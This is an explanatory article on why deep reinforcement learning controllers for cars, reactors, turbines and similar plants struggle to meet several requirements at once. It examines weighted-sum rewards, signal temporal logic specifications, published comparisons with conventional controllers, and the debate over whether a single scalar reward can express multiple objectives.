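# Why deep reinforcement learning controllers struggle to meet several requirements at once, and how reward design contributes

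## How a learned controller is trained and what it must satisfy

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network chooses actions, a program scores each result with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that its later choices earn more reward. Engineers have used the method to build controllers for cars, chemical reactors, wind turbines and other machinery. Such a controller usually has to meet several requirements at once. It must keep the system safe and bring some quantity to a target quickly, and it should not waste energy or wear out equipment. The reward, however, is one number. In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI*, Song, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared learned controllers with conventional ones on nine simulated industrial systems and suggested that rewarding only some requirements may overshadow the others. Researchers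 disagree about why learned controllers struggle to meet all their requirements. Some blame the single number, some the weights that engineers give its parts, and others the learning algorithm or the absence of firm limits.

Adaptive cruise control is a simple example of this difficulty. The car should hold the driver's set speed but never come closer than a safe distance to the vehicle ahead. In MathWorks' worked example *Train DDPG Agent for Adaptive Cruise Control*, the set speed is 30 m/s (108 km/h). The safe distance is 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel at the car's current speed, or 52 m at the set speed. The car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 3 m/s². If it drives at 30 m/s behind a vehicle doing 25 m/s, the gap shrinks by 5 m every second, so it cannot maintain both the set speed and the safe distance for long.

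### Plant, controller and feedback

The plant is the physical system under control, here the car on its road behind another vehicle. The controller is the program that reads the sensors and issues a command, here an acceleration. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) describes the feedback loop as sensing, computation and actuation. The controller measures the plant's behavior, compares it with the desired behavior and sends a correction, which changes the next measurement. Feedback lets a car hold its speed on a hill even if the controller has no advance information about the hill. It can also make a system oscillate or diverge, and it can pass sensor noise into the commands.

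Most conventional controllers in industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. With $e(t)$ as the error, the difference between the desired and the measured value, a PID controller issues the command

$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + k_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated past error and how the error is changing. Åström and Murray simulate a car at 20 m/s that meets a 4° slope. With only a proportional term, the car stays below 20 m/s on the hill, but an added integral term keeps opening the throttle until the car returns to that speed. A PID loop corrects only one error, so adaptive cruise control needs one loop for speed, another for distance and a rule for switching between them.

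Linear-quadratic control starts from a linear model of the plant and finds the command rule that minimises a total cost,

$$J = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q\,x + u^\top R\,u\right)dt,$$

where $x$ holds the deviations from the desired state, $u$ the commands, and the matrices $Q$ and $R$ the weights on each. The answer is a fixed rule, $u = -Kx$. Weights are therefore nothing peculiar to reinforcement learning. When Åström and Murray raised the weight on effort from 1 to 100 and then to 10,000 for a small model aircraft, its response became more and more sluggish. They also give a rule of thumb, due to Bryson and Ho, for choosing the weights: begin with the inverse square of the largest value of each variable, then adjust until response time, damping and effort reach an acceptable compromise.

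At every time step, model predictive control uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of commands over a short horizon. It applies only the first command, then solves the problem again from the new state. Lin, McPhee and Azad (2019), in *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, say its advantage over linear-quadratic control is that it handles hard constraints. The engineer can set a minimum gap as a limit on the solution, without having to weigh it against speed. MathWorks' *Adaptive Cruise Control System Using Model Predictive Control* applies the method to the same car. In an 80-second simulation in which the vehicle ahead repeatedly sped up and slowed down, the gap always stayed above the safe distance, and the car returned to its set speed whenever there was room.

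### States, actions and the return

A learned controller occupies the same place in the loop. According to MathWorks' *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems Applications*, the policy corresponds to the controller, the action to the control signal, and the environment to the plant and everything else outside the controller. The state is the set of quantities that, together with the action, is enough to predict what happens next. For the car, these are roughly its own speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead and that vehicle's speed. A policy is a rule that maps the state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. In a learned controller, that rule is a neural network.

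At each time step $t$ the learner receives a reward $r_t$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,r_{t+i}, \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, write the same objective as a cost to minimise, as control engineers tend to do; only the sign differs. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. Lin and colleagues used 0.99 with steps of a tenth of a second, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward thirty seconds away for about 5%. The objective is an expected value, so a policy with an excellent average can still have a rare, very bad run.

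The algorithms in common use for continuous commands train two networks. The actor is the policy. The critic predicts the return that will follow from a given action in a given state, and it learns by comparing each prediction with the reward that actually arrives plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. Training then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Many algorithms use the advantage for this purpose,

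$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's prediction for action $a$ in state $s$ and $V(s)$ its prediction for the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A positive advantage marks an action that does better than usual. In the MathWorks cruise-control example, training takes 500 simulated runs of up to a minute each. The vehicle ahead starts from a random position every time, and random noise on the commands makes the learner try accelerations that it would otherwise never test.

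Five actor-critic algorithms recur in the experiments on control:

- Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor that gives one exact action for each state, which suits commands such as acceleration.
- Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics, trusts the lower estimate and updates the actor less often, because DDPG's critic tends to overestimate.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far a single update can move the policy.
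- Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, so that the learner keeps exploring.
- Advantage actor-critic (A2C) takes the critic's one-step prediction error as its estimate of the advantage.

### Five kinds of requirement

A high return does not guarantee that the car kept its distance, so engineers need requirements that are separate from the reward and that they can check afterwards. Song and colleagues took their requirements from each system's documentation and sorted them into five kinds. The requirements for cruise control, over a 50-second run, are as follows:

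| Kind | Meaning | Cruise-control version |
|---|---|---|
| Hard safety | Must hold at every moment | The gap is never smaller than the safe distance |
| Soft deviation limit | Should hold; the average and largest violations count | The speed never exceeds the set speed |
| Steady state | The system settles and stays settled | For 40 seconds without a break, the gap is at least the safe distance plus 0.2 m |
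| Recovery | After a disturbance, the system returns in time | Whenever the gap drops below that level, it is back within 1 second |
| Liveness | Something useful eventually happens | At some moment the speed is at least 1 m/s |

The recovery requirement can require a controller to brake before the gap drops below the safe distance. Suppose the car instead starts braking at that moment, at its full 3 m/s² and with no delay in the brakes. Braking lowers the car's speed and with it the safe distance, but if the car is closing on the vehicle ahead at more than about 5.7 m/s, it still cannot restore the safe distance within a second.

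Liveness is on the list because a controller can be safe by doing nothing, like a parked car. One of the comparison methods in *DriveMind* (2025), a study of reward design for automated driving, used a reward made only of penalties. Agents trained on it gained nothing from making progress, and they converged to speeds near zero. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem in the Industrial Benchmark, a simulation of an industrial plant. The benchmark's standard reward is the negative of consumption plus fatigue, which the paper says "simply encourages inaction".

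Even together, the five formulas do not fully specify acceptable cruise control. A car that slows to 2 m/s and stays there while the vehicle ahead drives away satisfies all of them, because the soft limit covers only speeding and the liveness threshold is 1 m/s. The specification also needs a requirement on how closely the car follows the driver's set speed when the road is clear.

### Signal temporal logic

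The five requirements all involve time, and words like "always" and "within a second" are easy to misread. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for such statements about measured signals. Its two most useful operators are □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", each with a time interval attached. The hard safety requirement becomes

$$\Box_{[0,50]}\,(d_{rel} \ge d_{safe}),$$

where $d_{rel}$ is the gap and $d_{safe}$ the safe distance: at every moment from 0 to 50 seconds, the gap is at least the safe distance.

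The language also gives a score, usually called robustness, for how well a run meets a formula. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes it as approximately a signed distance: how far the signal could shift before the verdict changed. For a simple condition of the form $f \ge c$ the score is $f - c$. "Always" takes the smallest score over the interval and "eventually" takes the largest, so the hard safety score is

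$$\rho = \min_{0 \le t \le 50}\,\bigl(d_{rel}(t) - d_{safe}(t)\bigr).$$

If the car's smallest margin beyond the safe distance is 4 m, the run scores +4. If at its closest the car is 1.5 m inside the safe distance, the run scores −1.5, however well it behaved for the other 49 seconds. A liveness requirement is scored by the best moment of the run instead of the worst. In MathWorks' model the car starts at 20 m/s, so the score for "eventually at least 1 m/s" is already 19 at time zero, and nothing the controller does afterwards can lower it. This requirement therefore tests almost nothing, even though its formula is exact.

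*Ro-To-Go! Robust Reactive Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (Ilyes, Brudermüller and colleagues, 2025) describes this score as a common objective for robot control but notes that it depends on the history of the run. That makes it awkward to use with a learner that receives a reward at every step and chooses its action from the current state. The usual, simpler practice is to keep the requirements for checking and write a separate reward with a term for each thing that matters.

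### The weighted sum

For cruise control such a reward might be

$$r_t = -\,w_v\,\max(0,\,v_{set}-v_t)\; -\; w_d\,\max(0,\,d_{safe}-d_{rel})\; -\; w_u\,u_t^2 .$$

The first term penalises driving below the set speed, the second penalises a gap that is too short, and the third, the effort term, penalises hard acceleration or braking. The weights $w_v$, $w_d$ and $w_u$ set the relative importance of the three terms. The effort term is included because a reward based on error alone encourages commands that swing from one extreme to the other, according to *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

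Published rewards follow this pattern but vary considerably. *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation* (2025) gives deviation from the desired speed a weight of 5 and deviation from the desired distance a weight of 7.5, then adds a safety term that falls to −50 as a collision approaches. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) subtracts penalties for large and abrupt commands from a tracking term, and treats the result as a stand-in for the quadratic costs of traditional control. Lin and colleagues weighted gap error, effort and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) at one third each, and say they chose equal weights "without a specific purpose".

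MathWorks has no distance term at all. Its reward is

$$r_t = -(0.1\,e_t^2 + u_{t-1}^2) + M_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the error from a reference speed and $M_t$ is 1 when that error is at most 0.5 m/s and 0 otherwise. Distance enters only through the reference, which switches from the set speed to the speed of the vehicle ahead (if that is lower) once the gap is too short. Take a car that follows another at a steady 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m. The safe distance at that speed is 45 m, so the car is in permanent breach of the hard safety requirement. Its speed error and its acceleration are both zero, and it collects the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

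Adding a distance term does not solve the problem, because the ranking of policies then depends on the term's weight. The following example compares three policies using invented results, averaged over many runs. It omits effort and discounting and fixes $w_v$ at 1 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Policy | Speed shortfall (m/s) | Gap shortfall (m) | Average reward, $w_d = 1$ | Average reward, $w_d = 2$ |
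|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, brisk | 1 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| B, cautious | 4 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| C, clumsy | 5 | 1 | −6 | −7 |

Policy A ranks first with a distance weight of 1, although it regularly intrudes on the safe distance, and policy B ranks first with a weight of 2. The order changes at 1.5, even though the cars drive the same way whatever the weight. Changing units can also reverse the order. If the engineer measures the gap in feet and leaves the weight at 1, A's gap shortfall becomes 6.6 and B ranks first. This is a good reason to divide each term by a typical maximum before weighting it, as Lin and colleagues did with a nominal 15 m for the gap error.

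Policy C loses at both weights, and it would lose to B at any positive weights, because B is better on both speed and distance. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, give the standard definition that one policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates, so improving any of them on one objective means getting worse on another. Here the front consists of A and B. Training on a weighted sum produces only one fixed trade-off, and getting a different one requires training again with other weights. Dominance does not take thresholds into account, so A stays on the front even though only B meets the hard safety requirement.

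## What direct comparisons with conventional controllers found

A weighted sum can score a careless controller above a careful one, but only experiments can show how often training produces a careless one. In a study that first appeared in 2021, Song and colleagues collected nine industrial simulations in what they describe as the first public benchmark of its kind. Each simulation came with a working conventional controller, and they trained controllers to replace it.

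### Nine simulated systems

All nine systems run in Simulink, a MathWorks program that simulates a plant and its controller as connected blocks. Song and colleagues chose systems that had open code and enough documentation to design a reward from.

| System | Conventional controller | Commands from the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Model predictive | Acceleration |
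| Lane keeping | Model predictive | Steering angle |
| Automatic parking | Model predictive | Speed and steering angle |
| Chemical reactor | Model predictive | Coolant temperature |
| Rocket landing | Model predictive | Two thrusters |
| Engine fuel control | Proportional-integral with feedforward | Fuel |
| Wind turbine | PID and lookup table | Generator torque |
| Steam condenser | PID | Cooling water flow |
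| Water tank | PID | Pump voltage |

The researchers tried several learning algorithms, network settings and reward functions on each system and kept the best controllers. Their cruise-control reward included a distance term, unlike the one in the MathWorks example. The reward penalised the learner whenever the gap fell below the safe distance and gave it a bonus when the speed was close to its target. In *concrete example*, their walk-through of this system, a training run lasts 30 seconds, although the requirements cover 50 seconds.

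### Results under random inputs

For each system, Song and colleagues generated 100 random input signals, such as the acceleration of the vehicle ahead or the wind speed, and ran every controller on them. They counted the runs that met the hard safety requirement and those that met the liveness requirement. For the soft limit, they measured the average and largest deviations. They measured steady state by the share of time the system spent in the settled range, and recovery by the share of disturbances after which it returned in time. Recovery applied to only five of the systems and liveness to only four.

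The conventional controllers did at least as well as the learned ones on hard safety in seven systems. The exceptions were the steam condenser and the water tank, where the PID controllers briefly overshot and crossed the error limit. The learned controllers did well on hard safety in six systems but worse on parking, the wind turbine and the rocket. The learned controllers also held a steady state well wherever that was required. Every controller met the liveness requirement, although that requirement tests almost nothing for cruise control.

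The conflict between requirements was clearest in the parking task. The DDPG controller recovered well from disturbances but violated the hard safety limit, and Song and colleagues concluded that it was not reliable. They are inconsistent about the TD3 controller, listing its recovery as a weakness in the article but crediting it with better recovery in *rq1 performance*, their web notes on the same experiment.

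Learned controllers had good average soft deviation on parking, the rocket and the turbine, but these were the three systems where their largest soft deviations were not good. A reward added up over time favors a low average, and one large error hardly changes the total, whereas a hard safety requirement depends entirely on the worst moment. This mismatch could explain the failures even if no requirement had overshadowed another. The conventional controllers for the reactor and the engine also had good averages and poor extremes, so the pattern is not unique to learning.

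### Searching for inputs that break a requirement

In every system, at least one controller had no hard safety violations on any of the 100 random inputs. Random inputs may miss the rare dangerous ones, so Song and colleagues also used falsification, an automatic search for an input that makes the controller violate a requirement. The search simulates a few inputs, computes the robustness score of each run, and then tries new inputs that seem likely to lower the score. It succeeds when the score turns negative. For cruise control, the search varies how the vehicle ahead accelerates and brakes until the gap falls below the safe distance.

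Each controller faced 30 trials with each of four search methods, or 120 in all. The trials tested only hard safety. A trial ended after 300 simulations if the search had found no violation. The table shows how many trials ended in a violation, summed over the four methods.

| System | Conventional | DDPG | Other learned controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 21 | 2 | TD3 41, SAC 11 |
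| Lane keeping | 111 | 0 | PPO 117, A2C 119, SAC 118 |
| Parking | 0 | 120 | TD3 120 |
| Chemical reactor | 118 | 0 | PPO 0, TD3 0 |
| Rocket landing | 58 | 120 | none |
| Engine fuel control | 20 | 0 | PPO 40, A2C 34 |
| Wind turbine | 80 | 0 | PPO 0 |
| Steam condenser | 120 | 0 | PPO 0, A2C 0 |
| Water tank | 120 | 0 | TD3 0 |

The learned controllers compare far better with the conventional ones on these figures than they did in the random tests. DDPG is the only algorithm used in all nine systems. In seven of them, the searches made its controllers fail less often than the conventional ones, and in six of those seven the DDPG controllers never failed. In the other two systems, parking and the rocket, the DDPG controllers failed more often than the conventional ones, and did so in the first simulation of every trial.

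When a search finds no failures, the controller may be safe or the search may be too weak. Song and colleagues emphasize the second explanation and conclude that existing falsification tools are not effective enough for learned controllers. In *RQ2*, their notes on these tests, they suggest that a neural network creates more local minima where the search can get stuck. The engine results partly support them. One method found failures in the PPO and A2C controllers in all 30 trials and a second did in some, but the other two never did. The lane-keeping results count against them, because all four methods found failures in the PPO, A2C and SAC controllers in nearly every trial, and needed fewer simulations on average than for the conventional controller. These searches can therefore find failures in neural networks, and when all four methods find none, that is at least moderate evidence that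 the controller is safe.

### Two results that do not fit

Song and colleagues cite the wind turbine as one of two systems that are too demanding for a learned controller. However, three of the four falsification methods made the conventional turbine controller violate a requirement, in 30, 20 and 30 of their 30 trials, and none did so with either learned controller. Yet in *rq1 performance*, Song and colleagues write that the learned turbine controllers tested there, DDPG and TD3, violated hard safety many times under random inputs.

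The two tests may have used different definitions of safety. The article's formal requirement sets only one limit, which is that the pitch angle of the blades must not exceed 14.2° from 30 to 630 seconds. The web notes also include torque, rotation speed and the response time of the blade angle in turbine safety, so a controller could respect the pitch limit and still break one of the others. The learned controller also replaced only the part of the original design that sets the generator torque. A conventional PID loop still set the blade pitch, so checking the pitch limit is a weak test of the network alone. Song and colleagues do not say which limits the learned controllers broke under random inputs, so the contradiction remains unexplained.

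Parking has the opposite problem. In the web notes, all the parking controllers rarely violated hard safety under random inputs, but the falsification searches made both learned controllers fail at the first simulation in all 240 trials. That would be very unlikely if the searches drew their inputs the same way. Perhaps they covered a different range of starting positions, or always began from the same unfavourable one. The failures are real in either case, but they don't show how often the learned controllers would fail in ordinary use.

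### Hybrid controllers

Song and colleagues also combined conventional and learned controllers in three ways. A random hybrid picks one controller by chance, either every 0.1 seconds or every second. An average hybrid issues the mean of their commands. A scenario-dependent hybrid switches between them by rule. For example, it uses the controller that recovers quickly when the error is large and the one that tracks more precisely when the error is small.

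Song and colleagues tested the hybrids on cruise control, engine fuel control, the water tank and the chemical reactor. They recommend the scenario-dependent design, which they judged to outperform the others in most cases. For cruise control, its average error compared well with the conventional controller's. The designs ranked differently on hard safety alone. Over 480 trials per design, falsification searches found 38 failures in the scenario-dependent hybrids, 7 in the average hybrids and 2 in the random hybrids with 0.1-second switching. The random hybrids with one-second switching failed 154 times, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent control logic.

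The searches also made the plain DDPG controllers fail only twice on these four systems, so the hybrids did not improve on them in hard safety. Learned controllers already did well on these systems. Song and colleagues did not report hybrids for parking, the rocket or the turbine, where learned controllers most need improvement.

### The evidence for overshadowing

Song and colleagues give the overshadowing explanation in the article's discussion, not in its results. They also mention there that controlling several outputs at once is difficult, citing parking and the turbine as examples.

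The learned controllers' failures match the number of outputs better than the number of requirements. All five kinds of requirement applied to cruise control, lane keeping and parking, and at least one learned controller did well on the first two. The turbine had four kinds, and all four formulas concern the pitch angle, yet it still had failures. Learned controllers issued two commands only for parking and the rocket, and they failed every falsification trial on both. They issued one command for the other seven systems, including the turbine, so several outputs cannot explain the turbine failures. Nine systems are too few to settle the matter, because parking and rocket landing are also hard for other reasons.

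Testing for overshadowing would require changing the reward while keeping everything else the same. If a heavier weight on safety made the parking controller safe but less accurate, the reward would be the likely cause. Song and colleagues tried diverse rewards but published results only for the controllers they selected, without comparing the rewards. The lane-keeping controllers come closest to such a test, because four algorithms were used on the same plant and only DDPG passed. But the other three also differed from DDPG in their rewards, networks and training times, as the authors note in *rq1 performance*, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The turbine's reward gave different weights to several safety limits, so it did not reward one requirement and leave out the rest, though the weights may have been wrong.

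The missing experiment should be possible, because the *Replication Package* contains the nine models, the trained controllers and scripts for training new controllers. Training stops after 5,000 runs by default, but the user can stop it earlier based on the reward curve. A fair comparison of rewards would therefore also have to fix the length of training.

### Four algorithms trained on one cost

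In *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026) instead kept the reward the same for every algorithm. They compared a linear-quadratic controller with DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the plant and uses it to plan a short sequence of actions, much as model predictive control does. They scored speed, overshoot, effort and robustness separately. They also reviewed earlier work and found that many comparisons had used narrower measures. Oh (2024), for instance, compared three learning algorithms with model predictive control on chemical processes but scored them by total cost.

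The conventional controller adds integral action to the linear-quadratic design, so its state $x$ includes the accumulated tracking error as well as the state of the plant. The learned controllers received the same information, and their reward was the negative of the conventional controller's cost:

$$r_t = -\left(x_t^\top Q\,x_t + u_t^\top R\,u_t\right), \qquad Q = 10I,\quad R = 1,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Agyei and colleagues used these weights for all four plants and did not tune them for any.

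One plant is a linear model of a chemical reactor,

$$G(s) = \frac{-1.135s + 3.199}{s^2 + 4.719s + 5.47}.$$

The negative coefficient in the numerator makes the output move away from the target at first. A controller that reacts too forcefully to this initial dip will overshoot later. In the results below, rise time is how long the output takes to go from 10% to 90% of the target, and settling time is how long it takes to come within 2% of its final value and stay there. Squared error is the total over the run. Gain margin is how much the feedback strength could increase before the loop became unstable.

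| Controller | Rise time (s) | Overshoot (%) | Settling time (s) | Squared error | Gain margin (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 3.90 | 0 | 7.70 | 2.00 | 40.00 |
| DDPG | 2.30 | 0 | 6.10 | 1.20 | 2.14 |
| TD3 | 1.70 | 0.10 | 3.30 | 1.10 | 2.51 |
| PPO | 0.90 | 12.60 | 5.50 | 1.00 | 1.90 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.60 | 34.50 | 8.10 | 1.20 | 1.83 |

All the learned controllers rose faster than the conventional one, but TD-MPC2, the fastest, also overshot most and settled last. TD3 overshot barely more than the conventional controller and settled in less than half the time. The learned controllers' main disadvantage was that their faster response came with lower robustness. A gain margin of 40 dB is a factor of 100, whereas TD3's 2.51 dB is a factor of about 1.33, so the TD3 loop would be on the edge of instability if the real reactor responded a third more strongly than the model. The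 learned controllers' gain margins must be approximate, because gain margin is defined for linear loops and a neural network is not linear.

### What a shared cost can show

For a linear plant with a quadratic cost and no limits on the commands, no controller can achieve a lower cost than the linear-quadratic rule $u = -Kx$. Perfect learning would therefore reproduce this conventional controller. If a learned controller trained on the same cost behaves differently, the natural explanation is that training missed the optimum, because the cost weights are the same and cannot account for the difference.

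Several differences between the two problems weaken this argument. One is discounting. The learner minimises $\sum_k \gamma^k (x_k^\top Q x_k + u_k^\top R u_k)$, where the plant moves from step to step by $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k$. Substituting $\tilde{x}_k = \gamma^{k/2}x_k$ and $\tilde{u}_k = \gamma^{k/2}u_k$ turns this into an ordinary undiscounted problem for a slightly different plant,

$$\tilde{x}_{k+1} = \sqrt{\gamma}\,\left(A\tilde{x}_k + B\tilde{u}_k\right).$$

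Agyei and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$, so the factor is about 0.995 per step, a small change. The learned controllers also held each command for a tenth of a second, while the linear-quadratic cost is an integral over continuous time. Their commands had upper and lower limits too, but these can hardly have mattered on the reactor, since the conventional controller's largest command was 1.65 and TD-MPC2 reached 2.64.

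The set point is a more serious complication because holding the reactor at a new concentration requires a non-zero state and command. The linear-quadratic rule is optimal when the penalty applies to deviations from that resting point, but the published reward penalises the state and command themselves. It also penalises accumulated error, which builds up while the output is rising and which only an overshoot can cancel. If the training code follows the published formula, some overshoot may earn a better reward, so a learned controller could differ from the conventional one even if training succeeded.

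The differences among the learned controllers are stronger evidence. All four had the same reward function and weights, discount factor, time step and plant, yet their overshoot ranged from zero to 34.5%. A problem of this kind has only one optimal response from a given starting point, so at most one of the four can be optimal. On this plant, the weights alone did not determine how the controller balanced its requirements.

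The cost may also be part of the problem. DDPG and TD-MPC2 had the same total squared error, 1.20, although DDPG did not overshoot at all and TD-MPC2 overshot by more than a third. A quadratic cost can give similar scores to a slow approach and a fast one that overshoots, so a small error in learning can produce a large difference in a requirement that the cost does not include. Agyei and colleagues report each controller's errors and efforts but not the cost it achieved, which would show how far it was from the optimum.

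The shared cost also does not make the conventional controller a strong baseline. It was slow on the reactor partly because nobody had tuned its weights, $Q$ and $R$, for speed. An engineer who needed a faster response would change them and compute a new rule immediately.

### Other plants

The second plant, also linear, consists of two masses joined by a spring. The force acts on one mass, and the controller tries to position the other. The conventional controller had the fastest rise time, 1.40 seconds, and the smallest tracking error, but it overshot by 11.2%. TD3 took 2.50 seconds to rise and overshot by only 0.3%, using less than a third of the control effort. The conventional controller again had a much larger gain margin (21.15 dB against 2.85 dB for TD3), but it tolerated a loop delay of only 0.17 seconds, against 0.52 seconds for TD3. With the same cost function, the learned controllers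 had responded faster than the conventional one on the reactor but slower here, so learning had not simply made them more aggressive.

The proof of optimality no longer applies to the third plant, a nonlinear model of an underwater vehicle's steering. In the ordinary test, TD3 had a rise time of 0.3 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the conventional controller, but its rudder commands changed far more, with a total variation of 65.5 compared with 10.0. Agyei and colleagues then made the test much harder by requiring a larger turn, limiting the rudder's angle and speed, and adding a disturbance, sensor noise, and dynamics that the controllers had not been designed for. The conventional controller began to oscillate with growing amplitude. All four learned controllers stayed stable, although they had not been trained for these conditions.

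This is the clearest success for learning in the comparison, but stability was only one of the requirements. DDPG overshot the turn by 58%, TD3 by 46%, PPO by 23% and TD-MPC2 by 20%, and they took between 18 and 25 seconds to settle. The conventional controller failed because of windup, in which its integral term kept accumulating error while the rudder was already at its limit. Engineers have standard corrections for windup, but the baseline apparently had none. Agyei and colleagues caution that the result does not show superiority over methods designed for robustness. A fairer comparison would use a linear-quadratic controller with a windup correction, or model predictive control, which accounts directly for the rudder's limits.

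The last test used a real 27-gram quadrotor, which had to climb to 0.5 m, then to 1 m, and descend again. Agyei and colleagues trained the learned controllers on a simple linear model and transferred them to the aircraft, and all of them completed the sequence. The conventional controller rose in 0.30 seconds and overshot by 30%, while the learned ones took 0.60 to 0.80 seconds and overshot by 22% to 29%. The conventional controller overshot most in flight even though it had overshot least in simulation, by 17% compared with 33% to 50% for the learned ones.

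Agyei and colleagues conclude that learned controllers did not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action on standard regulation tasks. They think learned controllers are more promising for problems where conventional methods have fundamental limits.

### The best of five training runs

Each algorithm trained five times from different random starting points, and the results above come from the run with the highest return. This is reasonable for an engineer who can train five controllers and install the best, but it makes differences between algorithms hard to interpret. Only for the underwater vehicle do Agyei and colleagues also give averages over all five runs, and there the advantage of TD3 over DDPG disappears:

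| Underwater vehicle, ordinary test | DDPG, best run | TD3, best run | DDPG, five runs | TD3, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time (s) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.45 ± 0.08 | 0.44 ± 0.11 |
| Overshoot (%) | 10.1 | 8.6 | 10.24 ± 2.77 | 11.07 ± 3.71 |
| Settling time (s) | 4.5 | 2.8 | 3.40 ± 0.49 | 3.51 ± 0.80 |

The PPO results do not support Agyei and colleagues' claim that the small spread confirms that the selected runs are representative. The selected PPO run overshot by 9.9%, while the five PPO runs averaged 7.90% with a standard deviation of 0.42. That puts the selected run almost five standard deviations from the mean, but no value in a set of five can be more than two away. The two figures must come from different tests or different stages of training.

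The reactor results include no measure of spread across training runs. Trained on the same reward, TD3 overshot by 0.10% and TD-MPC2 by 34.5%, but the difference may be due as much to the random starting point as to the algorithm.

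## The view that a single reward number cannot express the requirements

The four algorithms that Agyei and colleagues compared all trained on the same reward, with untuned weights. Better weights might have helped, but some researchers think that for many sets of requirements no weights would be good enough, because a single number cannot express everything the engineer wants. Others reply that a single number can express any goal worth having. Much of the disagreement comes from different ideas of what it takes for a reward to express a goal.

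### The reward hypothesis

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed what he called the reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number received over time (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, went further and proposed that maximising a reward could account for intelligence and its associated abilities.

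"Reward is enough" argues that having several objectives is not a difficulty, because a single reward "can represent weighted combinations of objectives", as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. It describes methods designed for several objectives as solutions to special cases, which do not usually generalise, whereas a method that maximises one reward would also cover those cases.

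Engineers who write weighted sums are following the same idea, and the arithmetic behind it is sound. If $J_i(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ on the $i$-th term alone, the expected return on the weighted sum is

$$J_w(\pi) = w_1 J_1(\pi) + w_2 J_2(\pi) + \dots + w_k J_k(\pi).$$

Learning with fixed weights is therefore ordinary reinforcement learning, as *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) notes, so any standard algorithm applies.

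Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that the weighted sum restricts which policies can be optimal. Some good trade-offs are not optimal under any weights, and some preferences, such as strict priority for one objective, cannot be reduced to one number. They also argued that lists of rewards, not single rewards, are the more general case, because a single reward is a list with one entry. A method for lists can therefore handle a single reward, but not the other way round. This is true, but it does not show that a controller needs more than one reward. The claim about unreachable trade-offs matters more, and a small example is enough to test it.

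### A balanced policy that no weights select

Suppose a controller scores points for speed and for smoothness, and the engineer can choose among three policies. In every run, the first scores (10, 0), the second (4, 4) and the third (0, 10). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

With positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the fast, balanced and smooth policies score $10w_1$, $4w_1 + 4w_2$ and $10w_2$ respectively. The balanced policy beats the fast one only if $w_2 > 1.5\,w_1$, and it beats the smooth one only if $w_1 > 1.5\,w_2$, which cannot both be true. With equal weights of 1 the scores are 10, 8 and 10, and as the engineer shifts weight from speed to smoothness, the best policy switches directly from the fast one to the smooth one. If the specification requires at least 3 points on each objective, only the balanced policy is acceptable, but no choice of positive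 weights makes it the best. On a graph of the two objectives, it lies below the straight line between the other two policies, in what Vamplew and colleagues call a concave region of the front.

A fourth option is to flip a coin before each run and use the fast policy on heads and the smooth one on tails. This averages (5, 5), which is better than (4, 4) on both objectives. Judged by averages, then, using weights has not excluded any useful policy. Random mixtures fill in every dent in the front, so a policy in a dent is no longer efficient once the engineer accepts mixtures.

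An engineer who needs every run to be acceptable would reject the coin flip, because it never scores at least 3 on both objectives in the same run, whereas the balanced policy always does. A car that tailgates on half its trips and crawls on the other half may have good averages, but none of its trips are acceptable. In the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Csaba Szepesvári writes that randomness is hard to justify in applications such as automated driving because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. Pseudorandom numbers make a decision reproducible but do not answer those questions.

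### Which rankings one reward can reproduce

The example leaves open whether a single reward that is not a weighted sum could rank the policies as the engineer wants. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) answered this question for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. Nearly all rewards in control are Markov.

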